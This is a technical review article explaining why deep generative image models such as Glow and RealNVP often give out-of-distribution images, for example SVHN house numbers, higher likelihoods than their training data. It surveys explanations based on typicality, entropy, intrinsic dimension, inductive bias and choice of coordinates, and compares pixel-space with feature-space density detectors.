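The model does not generate such points because they occupy too little space. Normal samples lie about 55.4 from the centre and foreign ones about 27.7. From the inner distance to the outer, the density falls by a factor of e¹¹⁵², but the volume of a thin shell of fixed relative thickness grows by a factor of 2³⁰⁷², or about e²¹²⁹. The outer shell therefore holds about e⁹⁷⁷ times as much probability as the inner one.

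The *typical set* of a distribution is the region where the negative log density is close to its average, the *entropy* H:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

Here H is 4,359 nats. If we set the margin ε to 118, or three standard deviations of the log-density, the typical set is a shell between distances 53.3 and 57.5 from the mean, and it contains about 99.7 percent of samples. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. That image has the highest density, but the Gaussian's samples never look plain grey. They conjecture that deep generative models behave the same way, because their FashionMNIST model gave a plain black image the highest density of any input they had tried, yet never generated one.

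The smallest region that holds 99.7 percent of the samples is a solid ball, whereas the typical set is only a shell. The ball includes the centre because the density is higher there than in the shell. The interior adds almost nothing to the ball's volume, so accepting inputs that fall there does little harm unless out-of-distribution inputs concentrate in it.

The standard deviation in the Gaussian example is only 39 because the 3,072 values are independent. Neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated, so their scores vary more. Under Glow, the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 2,290 nats. If scores varied as little as in the Gaussian example, a gap that large would give an AUROC of 0 to many decimal places, but Choi and colleagues measured 0.075.

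### Smaller variance, higher density

In their 2018 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues had already looked for this pattern in pixel values. They approximated the log density near an average image x₀ by a constant, a slope term and a curvature term, and averaged the result over each of the two sources. The constant cancels when we subtract one average from the other, and the slope term vanishes if both sources have the mean x₀. This leaves

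E_out[log p(x)] − E_in[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_out − Σ_in)}

Σ_out and Σ_in are the covariance matrices of the two sources, ∇² log p(x₀) is the matrix of second derivatives (the curvature), and Tr sums the product's diagonal. In one dimension, the gap is half the curvature times the difference in variance. The curvature is negative near a peak, so the source with the smaller variance scores higher. In the Gaussian example, the curvature is −1 in every dimension and the variance differs by −0.75, so the gap is ½ × 3,072 × 0.75 = 1,152 nats.

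For a constant-volume flow, the determinant term has no curvature, and the rest simplifies to a weighted sum of three differences in variance, one for each colour channel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, and variances added up over the 1,024 pixel positions, the figures are:

| Channel | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

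The predicted advantage of house numbers is

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

where σ² is the variance of the flow's noise distribution and α₁, α₂ and α₃ depend on its weights. Squares cannot be negative, so house numbers should score higher whatever the weights are. This agrees with the finding that neither stopping early nor averaging five models removed the gap. The sign is the same for a flow trained on house numbers, which is why the threshold works in that direction. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. ImageNet has a larger variance than either, and a model trained on it gave both a higher density.

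They call the approximation crude, and its simplified form ignores how neighbouring pixels relate, because the three α's contain only the weights that mix the colours within a pixel. Shuffling the pixels of every house-number image in the same way would make the images look like static but would not change their total variance or predicted score. The general formula avoids this problem because it lets curvature differ between directions. Neighbouring pixels in photographs seldom differ much, so a trained model's density falls steeply when they do. Duarte and colleagues similarly attribute failures of density scores to the directions with the least variance, which dominate the density but may have little to do with what an image shows.

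### Splitting the score into entropy and fit

An exact account of the average gap comes from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. Let P be the normal source with density p, Q the foreign source, and M the model with density m. For any x,

log m(x) = log p(x) − log [p(x)/m(x)]

Over normal inputs, log p(x) averages −H(P), and the last logarithm averages KL(P‖M), the divergence of the normal source from the model. The average score of normal inputs is therefore −H(P) − KL(P‖M). By the same steps, the average score of foreign inputs is −H(Q) − KL(Q‖M). Subtracting gives

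E_P[log m(x)] − E_Q[log m(x)] = H(Q) − H(P) + KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M)

A density threshold works only if this gap is positive. KL(Q‖M) widens the gap and is larger when the foreign source differs more from the model, while KL(P‖M) narrows it and is larger when the model fits normal data worse. The gap is negative when the entropy of normal data exceeds that of foreign data by more than KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M). This can happen even with a perfect model, where KL(P‖M) = 0, if H(P) − H(Q) is larger than KL(Q‖P).

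The two Gaussians show both outcomes, in nats and with a perfect model each time:

| Normal spread | Foreign spread | H(Q) − H(P) | KL(Q‖P) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −2,129 | 977 | −1,152 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2,129 | 2,479 | 4,608 |

With perfect models, no pair of sources can produce a reversal in both directions, because adding the gaps for the two directions cancels the entropies and leaves the sum of two nonnegative divergences. This matches the asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

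A few extreme images could make the average gap negative even if most foreign inputs scored lower than most normal ones. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the foreign input outscores the normal one in at least a fraction 1 − v/μ² of pairs, where μ is the size of the average gap and v is the sum of the variances of the two scores. In the first row of the table, μ is 1,152 and v is 1,632, so the foreign input scores higher in at least 99.8 percent of pairs.

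They argued that CIFAR-10 is more complex than SVHN but did not measure the terms for real images, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Results from Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough estimate. No model can encode a source in fewer bits on average than its entropy. A Glow trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN test images, or 6,319 bits per image, so their entropy is at most about that. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 7,339 bits for the same images, so KL(Q‖M) is at least 1,020 bits. This divergence helps the detector, but CIFAR-10 test images take 10,641 bits, which is 4,322 more than SVHN images take under the SVHN-trained Glow. Subtracting 1,020 from 4,322 gives the gap of some 3,300 bits. Some of the 4,322 may reflect a poor fit to CIFAR-10 instead of higher entropy, and these figures don't show how much.

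Comparing the two models' densities explains why the CIFAR-10 model does not generate house numbers. The SVHN model gives a typical house number a density about 2¹⁰²⁰ times as high as the CIFAR-10 model does. The images for which this factor is at least 2⁵⁰⁰ probably include most house numbers. Their total probability under the SVHN model cannot exceed 1, so under the CIFAR-10 model it cannot exceed 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. A house number can still have a higher density under the CIFAR-10 model than a photograph does, because the photographs' total probability is spread over vastly more images.

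The entropy account has a weakness when P and Q do not overlap. A perfect model would then give images from Q a density of zero, KL(Q‖M) would be infinite, and the detector would never fail. Since real models give house numbers high densities, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that the models' imperfect fit may be part of the cause.

### Raising the entropy of unfamiliar images

If low entropy gives out-of-distribution images their high scores, adding noise to them should lower those scores. Kim tested this with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA by adding Gaussian noise only to the images of house numbers. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01, less than 3 of the 256 pixel levels.

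The entropy account predicts almost exactly this amount of noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0104 has an entropy of 3.46 bits per dimension, as many bits as Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow needed for CIFAR-10 test images. A noisy image source has at least the entropy of its noise, so house numbers with this much noise must need at least as many bits on average as the CIFAR-10 photographs, whatever the images show. The noise adds only about 0.1 to each channel's total variance of around 50, so the house numbers still "sit inside" CIFAR-10. Total pixel variance therefore cannot determine the ranking in an ordinary Glow.

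A real detector does not know which images are foreign, so Kim's method decides how much noise to add by similarity. An existing image classifier, ResNet-152, turns every normal training image into a list of features, and the method stores these lists in a *memory bank*. For each test image, it finds the highest cosine similarity λ to any stored list, adds noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ), and uses a flow to score the result. Kim calls this Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation. The AUROCs on ten pairs were:

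| Normal | Foreign | Density alone | Density after noise | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
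| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The method corrects the ranking on every pair that density alone reverses. But the similarity used to set the noise strength is by itself at least as good a detector on nine of the ten pairs, and trails by only 0.0003 on the other. Kim does not claim that the method beats it. When Kim replaced the test image with pure noise of the chosen strength, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was still 0.994. The flow gives stronger noise a lower density, so its score in this test just reflects the similarity.

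To show that the flow can contribute something, Kim replaced the similarities with random numbers that separated the sources poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.76. Scoring with the flow raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. However, the normal images in this test were house numbers, for which density without any added noise already scores at least 0.995. Adding noise guided by a poor similarity measure therefore made detection much worse. The ten pairs are good evidence for the memory bank, but the experiment that added noise only to house numbers is better evidence for the role of entropy.

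### Thin surfaces with almost no probability

Kamkari and colleagues measure simplicity by dimension instead of entropy. The *local intrinsic dimension* of a data point is the number of independent directions in which one can move from it while staying on the surface that the data lie near. A point on a circle drawn on paper has a local intrinsic dimension of 1, although the paper has two dimensions. Simple images such as digits can vary in fewer ways than photographs, so they should lie on a surface of lower dimension.

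In a three-dimensional example, a model consists of two Gaussian clusters far apart. The normal cluster is a disc, with spread σ in two directions and a much smaller spread ε in the third. The foreign cluster is a needle, with spread σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and the model draws from it with a small probability δ. If ε is smaller than σδ, the density is higher at the centre of the needle than at the centre of the disc. With σ = 1, δ = 1/1,000 and ε = 1/10,000, it is about ten times higher, even though only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle.

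The ratio of the needle's density to the normal cluster's is multiplied by σ/ε for each further direction in which the needle is thin and the cluster is not. If clothing images vary in hundreds of directions in which digit images barely do, δ can be so small that nobody will ever see a digit among the samples, while digits still get the higher density. Training does little to remove such a needle, because putting a share δ of the probability on it lowers the average log density of normal images by only about δ nats.

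This shows how a model can give high density to images it never generates, but not why a model trained without digits would have a narrow peak in density around them. Kamkari and colleagues admit that this could look like "an unbelievable coincidence". They cite earlier findings that flows focus on correlations between nearby pixels, which simple images from other datasets share with the training data.

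Their detector accepts an image only if both its density and its local intrinsic dimension are high enough. It estimates the dimension from the trained model. For a flow, it counts the independent directions in which a small change to the noise noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, it adds a little noise to the image many times and computes the gradient of the log density each time, which should point back to the surface. The dimension is the number of pixel values minus the number of independent gradient directions. Calibrating what counts as noticeable requires only normal training images.

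Omniglot, which appears in these results, is a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| Normal | Foreign | Flow: density | Flow: both | Diffusion: density | Diffusion: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |

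On four other pairs, with MNIST or SVHN as the normal data, the combination was never worse than density alone. This is partly because of how Kamkari and colleagues computed the AUROC. Many settings of the two thresholds produce the same false alarm rate, and for each rate they used the setting that caught the most foreign images. Setting the dimension threshold so low that it rejects nothing leaves only the density detector, so the combination cannot do worse. Someone without foreign examples could not pick the best settings and should expect somewhat lower results. But a rise from 0.063 to 0.936 is too large to come from the choice of thresholds alone, so the dimension estimate must contain information that the density lacks.

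### Where the explanations overlap

For the two Gaussians, most of these accounts describe the same fact. Halving the spread cuts the variance to a quarter, lowers the entropy by 2,129 nats and moves the samples closer to the centre than the shell of typical points. If the spread shrinks almost to nothing in only some directions, the source becomes one of Kamkari and colleagues' needles, with a lower intrinsic dimension and a much lower entropy. Kamkari and colleagues agree that their account partly matches the entropy account. But they assume that normal and foreign images lie on separate surfaces, and they read the entropy and typical-set accounts as assuming an overlap.

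The accounts differ more in what they explain about real images. Typical sets explain why plain images can have the highest density and never appear among samples, but not why images of house numbers score higher than photographs rather than lower. Variance predicts that ranking, its asymmetry and the effect of fading images towards grey, but it doesn't explain why adding a little noise reverses the order. Entropy explains the effect of noise as well, and it fits Bomatter and colleagues' finding that blurred photographs score higher, since blurring removes detail. But entropy is a property of a source, so it cannot classify a single image. Local intrinsic dimension can, and it also explains the asymmetry and why images with high density can be missing from samples.

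Photographs turned upside down don't fit any of these explanations. Flipping only rearranges the pixels, so it leaves the entropy, total variance and intrinsic dimension of the source unchanged. The average gap therefore equals KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M), which is positive for a perfect model because upright and upside-down photographs have different distributions. Choi and colleagues' AUROC of 0.506 suggests that the difference was close to zero for Glow. In that case, the density score failed because Glow had barely learned which way up photographs go.

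## Would a perfect density model solve the problem?

A perfect model would, on average, give upright photographs a higher density than upside-down ones. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think that house numbers are a similar case. They consider the density threshold sound and think it fails because the models misestimate the density of images unlike their training data. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the true density can rank inputs badly, because the ranking depends on the scale used to measure them.

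### No score detects every foreign source

Zhang and colleagues prove that any detector that reduces an input to a single score needs some assumption about out-of-distribution data, even if it uses the exact distribution of normal data.

Suppose the normal source is 12 tosses of a fair coin, and the score is the number of heads. A foreign source could toss a fair coin 12 times and then report all the heads first. Its records look nothing like those of the normal source, but the number of heads has the same distribution. A detector using this score flags both sources equally often, whichever numbers of heads it flags, so its power equals its false alarm rate. The density score also fails because every ordered record has probability 1/4096 under the normal source. For the same reason, it could not detect even a coin with heads on both sides.

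The same construction works against other scores. It replaces each normal input with one that has the same score but is chosen by a different rule. The new inputs have a different distribution from the normal ones, but their scores have the same distribution, so the AUROC is 0.5. This only requires that enough different inputs share a score, which is hard to avoid when the score condenses 3,072 numbers into one. For the density score, Zhang and colleagues use a two-dimensional Gaussian whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. Moving every sample onto a diagonal line at the same distance from the centre leaves the scores unchanged. A typicality test also fails, because it too depends only on the density.

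So no detector can be better than all others against every foreign source. But the theorem establishes only that undetectable sources exist, and house numbers need not be one of them.

### How small an error is enough?

Nalisnick and colleagues used their typical-set explanation for the model's distribution, but later researchers applied it to the data distribution as well. If they are right, house numbers have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution but lie in a region too small for samples to land there. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) left open whether this or poor model calibration explains the high densities that models assign to such images. It noted that some energy-based models, which learn a density only up to a constant factor, give out-of-distribution images lower densities, although its experiments suggested that those densities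 could be inaccurate.

Zhang and colleagues object that this explanation requires the two sources to overlap. If both can produce the same image, no method can separate them perfectly, and a wrong model may detect better than the right one. To demonstrate the latter, they treated a published Glow as the true source and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted the source worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but its AUROC against CelebA was higher (0.98 against 0.96 for the true density). They consider such consequences implausible for real image sets. That is a weak reason to reject overlap, because an error rate above zero may still be negligible, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma does not imply that p_in alone gives the best test.

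They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For example, if each of 100 independent binary digits is 1 with probability 75 percent, typical sequences have about 75 ones. The all-ones sequence is therefore not typical, although it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-ones sequence keeps the set the same size and makes it slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore do not explain why the all-ones sequence should count as out-of-distribution.

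Their own explanation is that the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, so a perfect model would give it a density of zero. Real models mistakenly put some probability on house numbers, and even a small amount can make detection fail. Suppose the normal source produces a million images with equal probability, and the foreign source produces 10,000 others. A model that moves 1 percent of the probability to the foreign images gives each of them 0.000001 and each normal image 0.00000099. Every foreign image then scores higher than every normal one, so the AUROC is 0, even though 99 percent of the model's samples are normal and the average log probability of normal images has fallen by only 0.01 nats. If there are only 100 foreign images, moving 0.01 percent also gives an AUROC of 0.

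The same calculation gives a far smaller number for real images. The Glow figures from earlier were 10,641 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 6,319 for a house number, each under a model trained on its own kind of image. These correspond roughly to 2¹⁰⁶⁴¹ equally probable photographs and 2⁶³¹⁹ equally probable house numbers. A model of photographs would therefore rank house numbers level with photographs if it moved only 2⁻⁴³²² of its probability to them, or about one part in 10¹³⁰¹. Neither a test on held-out photographs nor a batch of samples could reveal an error that small.

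### What the networks learn instead

Training does not correct such errors, because the training score depends only on the density at the training images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) prove this by construction in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They start with any bounded density and any finite set of foreign images. They keep the density unchanged in balls around the training images that are small enough to hold at most half of the probability, and move the rest into tiny balls around the foreign images. The training score stays the same, while the density at the foreign images can be as high as we like. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) had made the related point that many different density models are plausible given the same training data, so there is little reason to trust any single one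 on foreign inputs.

What a network does away from its training data therefore depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning the assumptions built into its architecture and training procedure. Glow and RealNVP consist of *coupling layers*. Each layer splits the values of an image into two groups, a and b, leaves group a alone and changes group b:

y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a))

A neural network computes s and t from group a. The layer adds the sum of the s values to the log density, so large values of s raise it. But they also magnify x_b + t, which moves the result away from the centre of the noise distribution and lowers the density. This second effect is small only if −t predicts x_b accurately. An image therefore gets a high density if the layers can predict one group of its pixels from the other.

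The groups often form a checkerboard, so every pixel the flow predicts has neighbours in the other group. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits just as well as those of clothing. Plain backgrounds are the easiest to predict, which is consistent with smooth, simple images getting high densities.

They then made the flow predict the top or bottom half of an image from the other half. The first layer's prediction was poor. The second and third layers reproduced the missing halves of digits almost perfectly, which should be impossible for a network trained only on clothing. They could do so because the first layer had encoded the top half of the image in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. This encoding also works for almost any image.

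Kirichenko and colleagues inserted a bottleneck into the network that computes s and t to discourage both shortcuts. The bottleneck forced the network's information through as few as 10 numbers. The flow then gave clothing a higher density than digits, without lowering the density of clothing. The bottleneck helped less in a flow trained on CelebA, where house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces.

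In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) measured how much of Glow's density comes from such local patterns. They subtracted from each pixel the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, recorded how common each difference was, and scored each image by adding up the log frequencies. This simple score ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN images much as Glow did, with a rank correlation above 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). For a small Glow trained only on 8 by 8 pixel patches, the correlation reached 0.95.

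They also combined pairs of images, taking the amplitudes of the Fourier transform (the strength of coarse and fine patterns) from one and the phases (the positions of those patterns) from the other. The content of the second image was still recognisable in the result, but the result's density had a correlation above 0.8 with the first image's density and below 0.05 with the second's.

Even the training data made little difference to the ranking. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glows on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small pictures. The rank correlation between any two models' scores was above 0.96. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 therefore ranked images almost the same way as the one trained on SVHN's house numbers, so the ranking is little help in deciding which of the two kinds of image is normal.

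The model contains information about an image's subject, but other terms in the log density outweigh it. Glow processes an image at three scales and sums their contributions to get the log density. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the full density had an AUROC of 0.088 against SVHN, while the contribution of the coarsest scale alone had an AUROC of 0.929.

Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with layers that connect every pixel to every other. The fit to FashionMNIST worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension, but the AUROC against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81. So if estimation error causes poor detection, it matters which images the model assigns the wrong density, and the average size of the error is a poor guide to detection.

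The best evidence that these errors are avoidable comes from training that penalises them. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for high densities on Tiny Images, and the AUROC of its plain density score against SVHN rose from 0.088 to 0.955. Zhang and colleagues lowered the density of foreign images in PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, without lowering the density of normal images. These networks can therefore represent a density that ranks the images correctly, but ordinary training does not produce it. But the penalty requires examples of foreign images.

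### The true density depends on the scale

Le Lan and Dinh assume a perfect model from the start. To see their point, suppose the time x between two customers, in minutes, follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, so its density is e^(−x). If we record ln x instead, the change-of-variables formula gives a density of x · e^(−x).

| | x = 4 | x = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Density of x | 0.018 | 0.990 |
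| Density of ln x | 0.073 | 0.0099 |
| Density ratio of rate 1 to rate 1/2, on either scale | 0.27 | 1.99 |

With a 5 percent false alarm rate, the decisions for x = 4 and x = 0.01 reverse between the two scales. When waits are measured in minutes, the threshold flags those longer than 3.00, so it flags x = 4 and accepts x = 0.01. On the log scale, it flags waits shorter than 0.042 minutes or longer than 4.76 minutes, so it accepts x = 4 and flags x = 0.01. The density is exact on both scales, and the measurements contain the same information.

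The ratio in the last row does not change, because switching to logarithms multiplies the density at x by the same factor under both rates. That factor cancels, just as h(x) did, so a wait of four minutes favours the slower rate by 3.7 to 1 on any scale.

Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can give every input the same density. For example, if we replace each waiting time by the share of waits that are shorter, the result is uniform between 0 and 1. Every input then has a density of 1, and neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell them apart. Transforming one coordinate at a time does the same in many dimensions. They also prove that practically any positive score s(x) can serve as the density. If we stretch one coordinate at each point by p(x)/s(x), where p(x) is the original density, the density is divided by that factor and becomes s(x). Practically any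 ranking of the inputs is therefore the density ranking in some coordinates.

Mapping the data to a well-known distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not determine which inputs are unusual either. In two or more dimensions, an invertible change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the distribution unchanged.

From this they derive the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should give the same answer in any continuous, invertible coordinates, because changing coordinates loses no information about the object. The density threshold violates this principle. Choosing a sensible scale already requires a view about what foreign inputs are like, even if some scales are more sensible than others and nobody would use most of the transformations in these proofs. Bishop's uniform alternative makes such a view explicit,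 and it depends on the scale, since a source that is uniform in minutes is not uniform in log minutes.

### Do 8-bit images escape the argument?

Pixel values are integers, so there are finitely many possible images of a given size. An invertible relabelling leaves each image's probability unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction does not apply directly to discrete inputs.

This reply also partly covers flows. Researchers add uniform noise to pixel values, which spreads each image over a cube of volume 1, so the average density in that cube equals the probability of the image. For a flow trained this way, the pixel scale is therefore the one on which density corresponds to probability.

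However, the probabilities depend on which inputs someone decides to count as different. A clock that rounds waiting times to the nearest fiftieth of a minute makes a very short wait more probable than a wait of four minutes. A clock whose steps are each 10 percent longer than the last makes the four-minute wait about seven times as probable as one of 0.01 minutes. Cameras and file formats involve similar choices, such as dividing brightness into 256 levels or shrinking a picture to 32 by 32 pixels.

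Le Lan and Dinh illustrate this with a picture of 15,625 pixels. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and nearly all the others have one of a thousand almost black shades. Each of these shades is as rare as white, so a probability threshold does not single out the white pixels, although anyone looking at the picture would. If we counted all the dark shades as one color, white would be a thousand times rarer than that color. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a similar example with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a typical dog breed is a hundred times rarer than a typical cat breed. A probability threshold on breeds would then flag dogs before cats, which does not help to detect other animals.

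The reply is right that coordinates do not cause the reversal on image benchmarks, as the PixelCNN result already showed. Schirrmeister and colleagues found the same reversal with PixelCNN++, which had an AUROC of 0.126 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Le Lan and Dinh suggest that unstated assumptions about representation may explain such failures more simply than a poor fit does. That is possible only if these assumptions include how finely one distinguishes images.

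### Is the probability of a house number really zero?

Another answer to the coordinates argument, from Zhang and colleagues, is that a change of coordinates multiplies a density by a finite factor, so a density of zero remains zero. A perfect density model therefore detects foreign inputs in any coordinates if the normal source can never produce them.

Le Lan and Dinh respond that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes every image possible. This is true but hardly matters in pixel coordinates. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one pixel level, and an image of a house number differs from the nearest photograph by 20 levels in each of its 3,072 values. Its density is then lower than the photograph's by a factor of e⁶¹⁴⁴⁰⁰, so it would still rank far below ordinary photographs.

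Mistakes in collecting the data are a more serious problem. Suppose each image in CIFAR-10 had a one-in-a-billion chance of being a house number included by mistake. House numbers would then make up a billionth of the true distribution. On the rough count above, a share of 2⁻⁴³²² is enough to give typical house numbers the same density as typical photographs, and a billionth is about 2⁴²⁹² times larger. A perfect model of this distribution would correctly give typical house numbers a far higher density than typical photographs, because the house numbers' share of the probability is spread over far fewer images.

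Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test whether the two sources overlap. Their argument works only if the probability of a house number is zero or extremely small. A tiny impurity in the data can make even a perfect model fail, for the same arithmetical reason that a tiny modelling error can.

### Better models, worse detectors

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that improving a density model is the wrong aim, because p_in(x) alone does not determine the likelihood ratio. In its simplest example, normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign data follow the same curve centred on 2. The model is also a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, but with an adjustable mean μ. For a few values of μ, the results work out as follows:

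| Model mean μ | Loss in average log density (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| Towards −∞ | unlimited | approaches 0.921 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

As with the shifted Gaussian earlier, the perfect model raises avoidable false alarms on the left. If μ is far to the left, the density falls steadily from left to right and so ranks the inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. But an error of the same size in the other direction reduces the detector's performance to chance. The example is therefore not a reason to use worse models, since choosing a helpful error requires knowing where the foreign data are.

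The second test used the features that ResNet-50, an image classifier, computes for ImageNet photographs. The model was a mixture of Gaussians, one for each of the 1,000 classes, with a shared covariance matrix estimated from the data. The researchers gradually replaced this matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. As they did so, the model assigned lower density to normal test data, but its AUROC for detecting images from other categories rose throughout. The explanation Duarte and colleagues gave for other failures probably applies here too. The directions of least variance dominate the density, and new categories may differ in other directions. RealNVP models of various sizes trained on CelebA showed a less regular pattern. The worst-fitting models were poor at detecting CIFAR-10, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.

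The third test used a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Its score, based on the training loss, approximates a lower bound on the log density. The score detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist fairly well but failed on Describable Textures, a collection that includes images of striped surfaces. The model often restored textures accurately even after the researchers added noise up to step 147 of 249, although its training data did not include them. This resembles the coupling layers' success at predicting digits. It is evidence that a newer type of model has a similar bias, and fits the estimation-error account at least as well as it fits the claim that density is the wrong quantity.

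### What each side has established

Zhang and colleagues better explain why current models fail. Likelihood scores mostly reflect local regularities that many kinds of image share, and training against out-of-distribution images can stop a model from scoring them higher than normal images without worsening its fit to the normal ones. They have not shown that a perfect model would succeed, because that depends on an assumption about the true distribution that nobody can check.

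Le Lan and Dinh showed that even a perfect density ranks inputs only relative to a choice of scale, or of categories if the data are discrete. This rules out any general guarantee for a density threshold, but it does not explain why house numbers score higher than photographs. A perfect model would solve the problem for inputs that the normal source could never produce. For inputs that the normal source produces rarely, one would still have to compare their density under that source with their density under some other source.

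## Does density work better on learned features than on pixels?

If practically any ranking of images is the density ranking in some coordinates, a detector needs well-chosen coordinates. Pixel values are a poor choice because patterns that most images share dominate the density. A popular alternative is to take the coordinates from a neural network already trained for another purpose. This *encoder* E, often an image classifier without its last layer, turns an image x into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, its *features* z = E(x). A second network learns the density of these features on normal images, and the detector flags an image if log p(z|θ) is below a threshold.

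### What the encoder changes

Many images share the same features, so an encoder is not an invertible change of coordinates. The density at z adds up the probability of every image that maps to z. If two photographs of a horse differ only in the texture of the grass, a good encoder gives them nearly the same features, so the texture hardly affects the score. The encoder also determines distance and volume in feature space. Training a network to tell horses from trucks pushes their features apart and leaves few normal images in between, so an input that lands there gets a low density.

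Suppose an image consists of 101 values, one for the subject and 100 for the background. In normal images, each value follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Foreign images have another subject, with a mean of 4, and plainer backgrounds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The exact density of normal data then gives these results:

| Values the detector keeps | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 101 | below 0.001 |
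| The subject | 0.995 |
| One background value | 0.30 |

An encoder that discards the background corrects the ranking, but one that keeps the wrong value leaves it reversed. Any test on features is also a test on pixels, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no encoder can beat the best pixel detector. In the example, that detector would use the plain backgrounds as evidence. An encoder can help only by removing differences that mislead a density score.

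### The same flow on pixels and on features

Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP flows on pixels and on the features of EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The AUROCs were:

| Normal | Foreign | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
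| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

EfficientNet produces 1,792 features, more than half the number of pixel values (3,072), so high dimensionality alone cannot explain why density fails on pixels.

### Diffusion densities on ImageNet features

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, conclude that likelihood "is not inherently flawed" and attribute its failures to the properties of image space. They trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and another on features from ResNet-18, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The pixel model gave higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, while the feature model did the reverse. They show this with histograms, but others report AUROCs for the same pair of datasets. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling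 Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, list an AUROC of 0.091 for a diffusion model's approximate density on pixels. Järve and colleagues obtained 0.933 for a diffusion density on ResNet-18 features.

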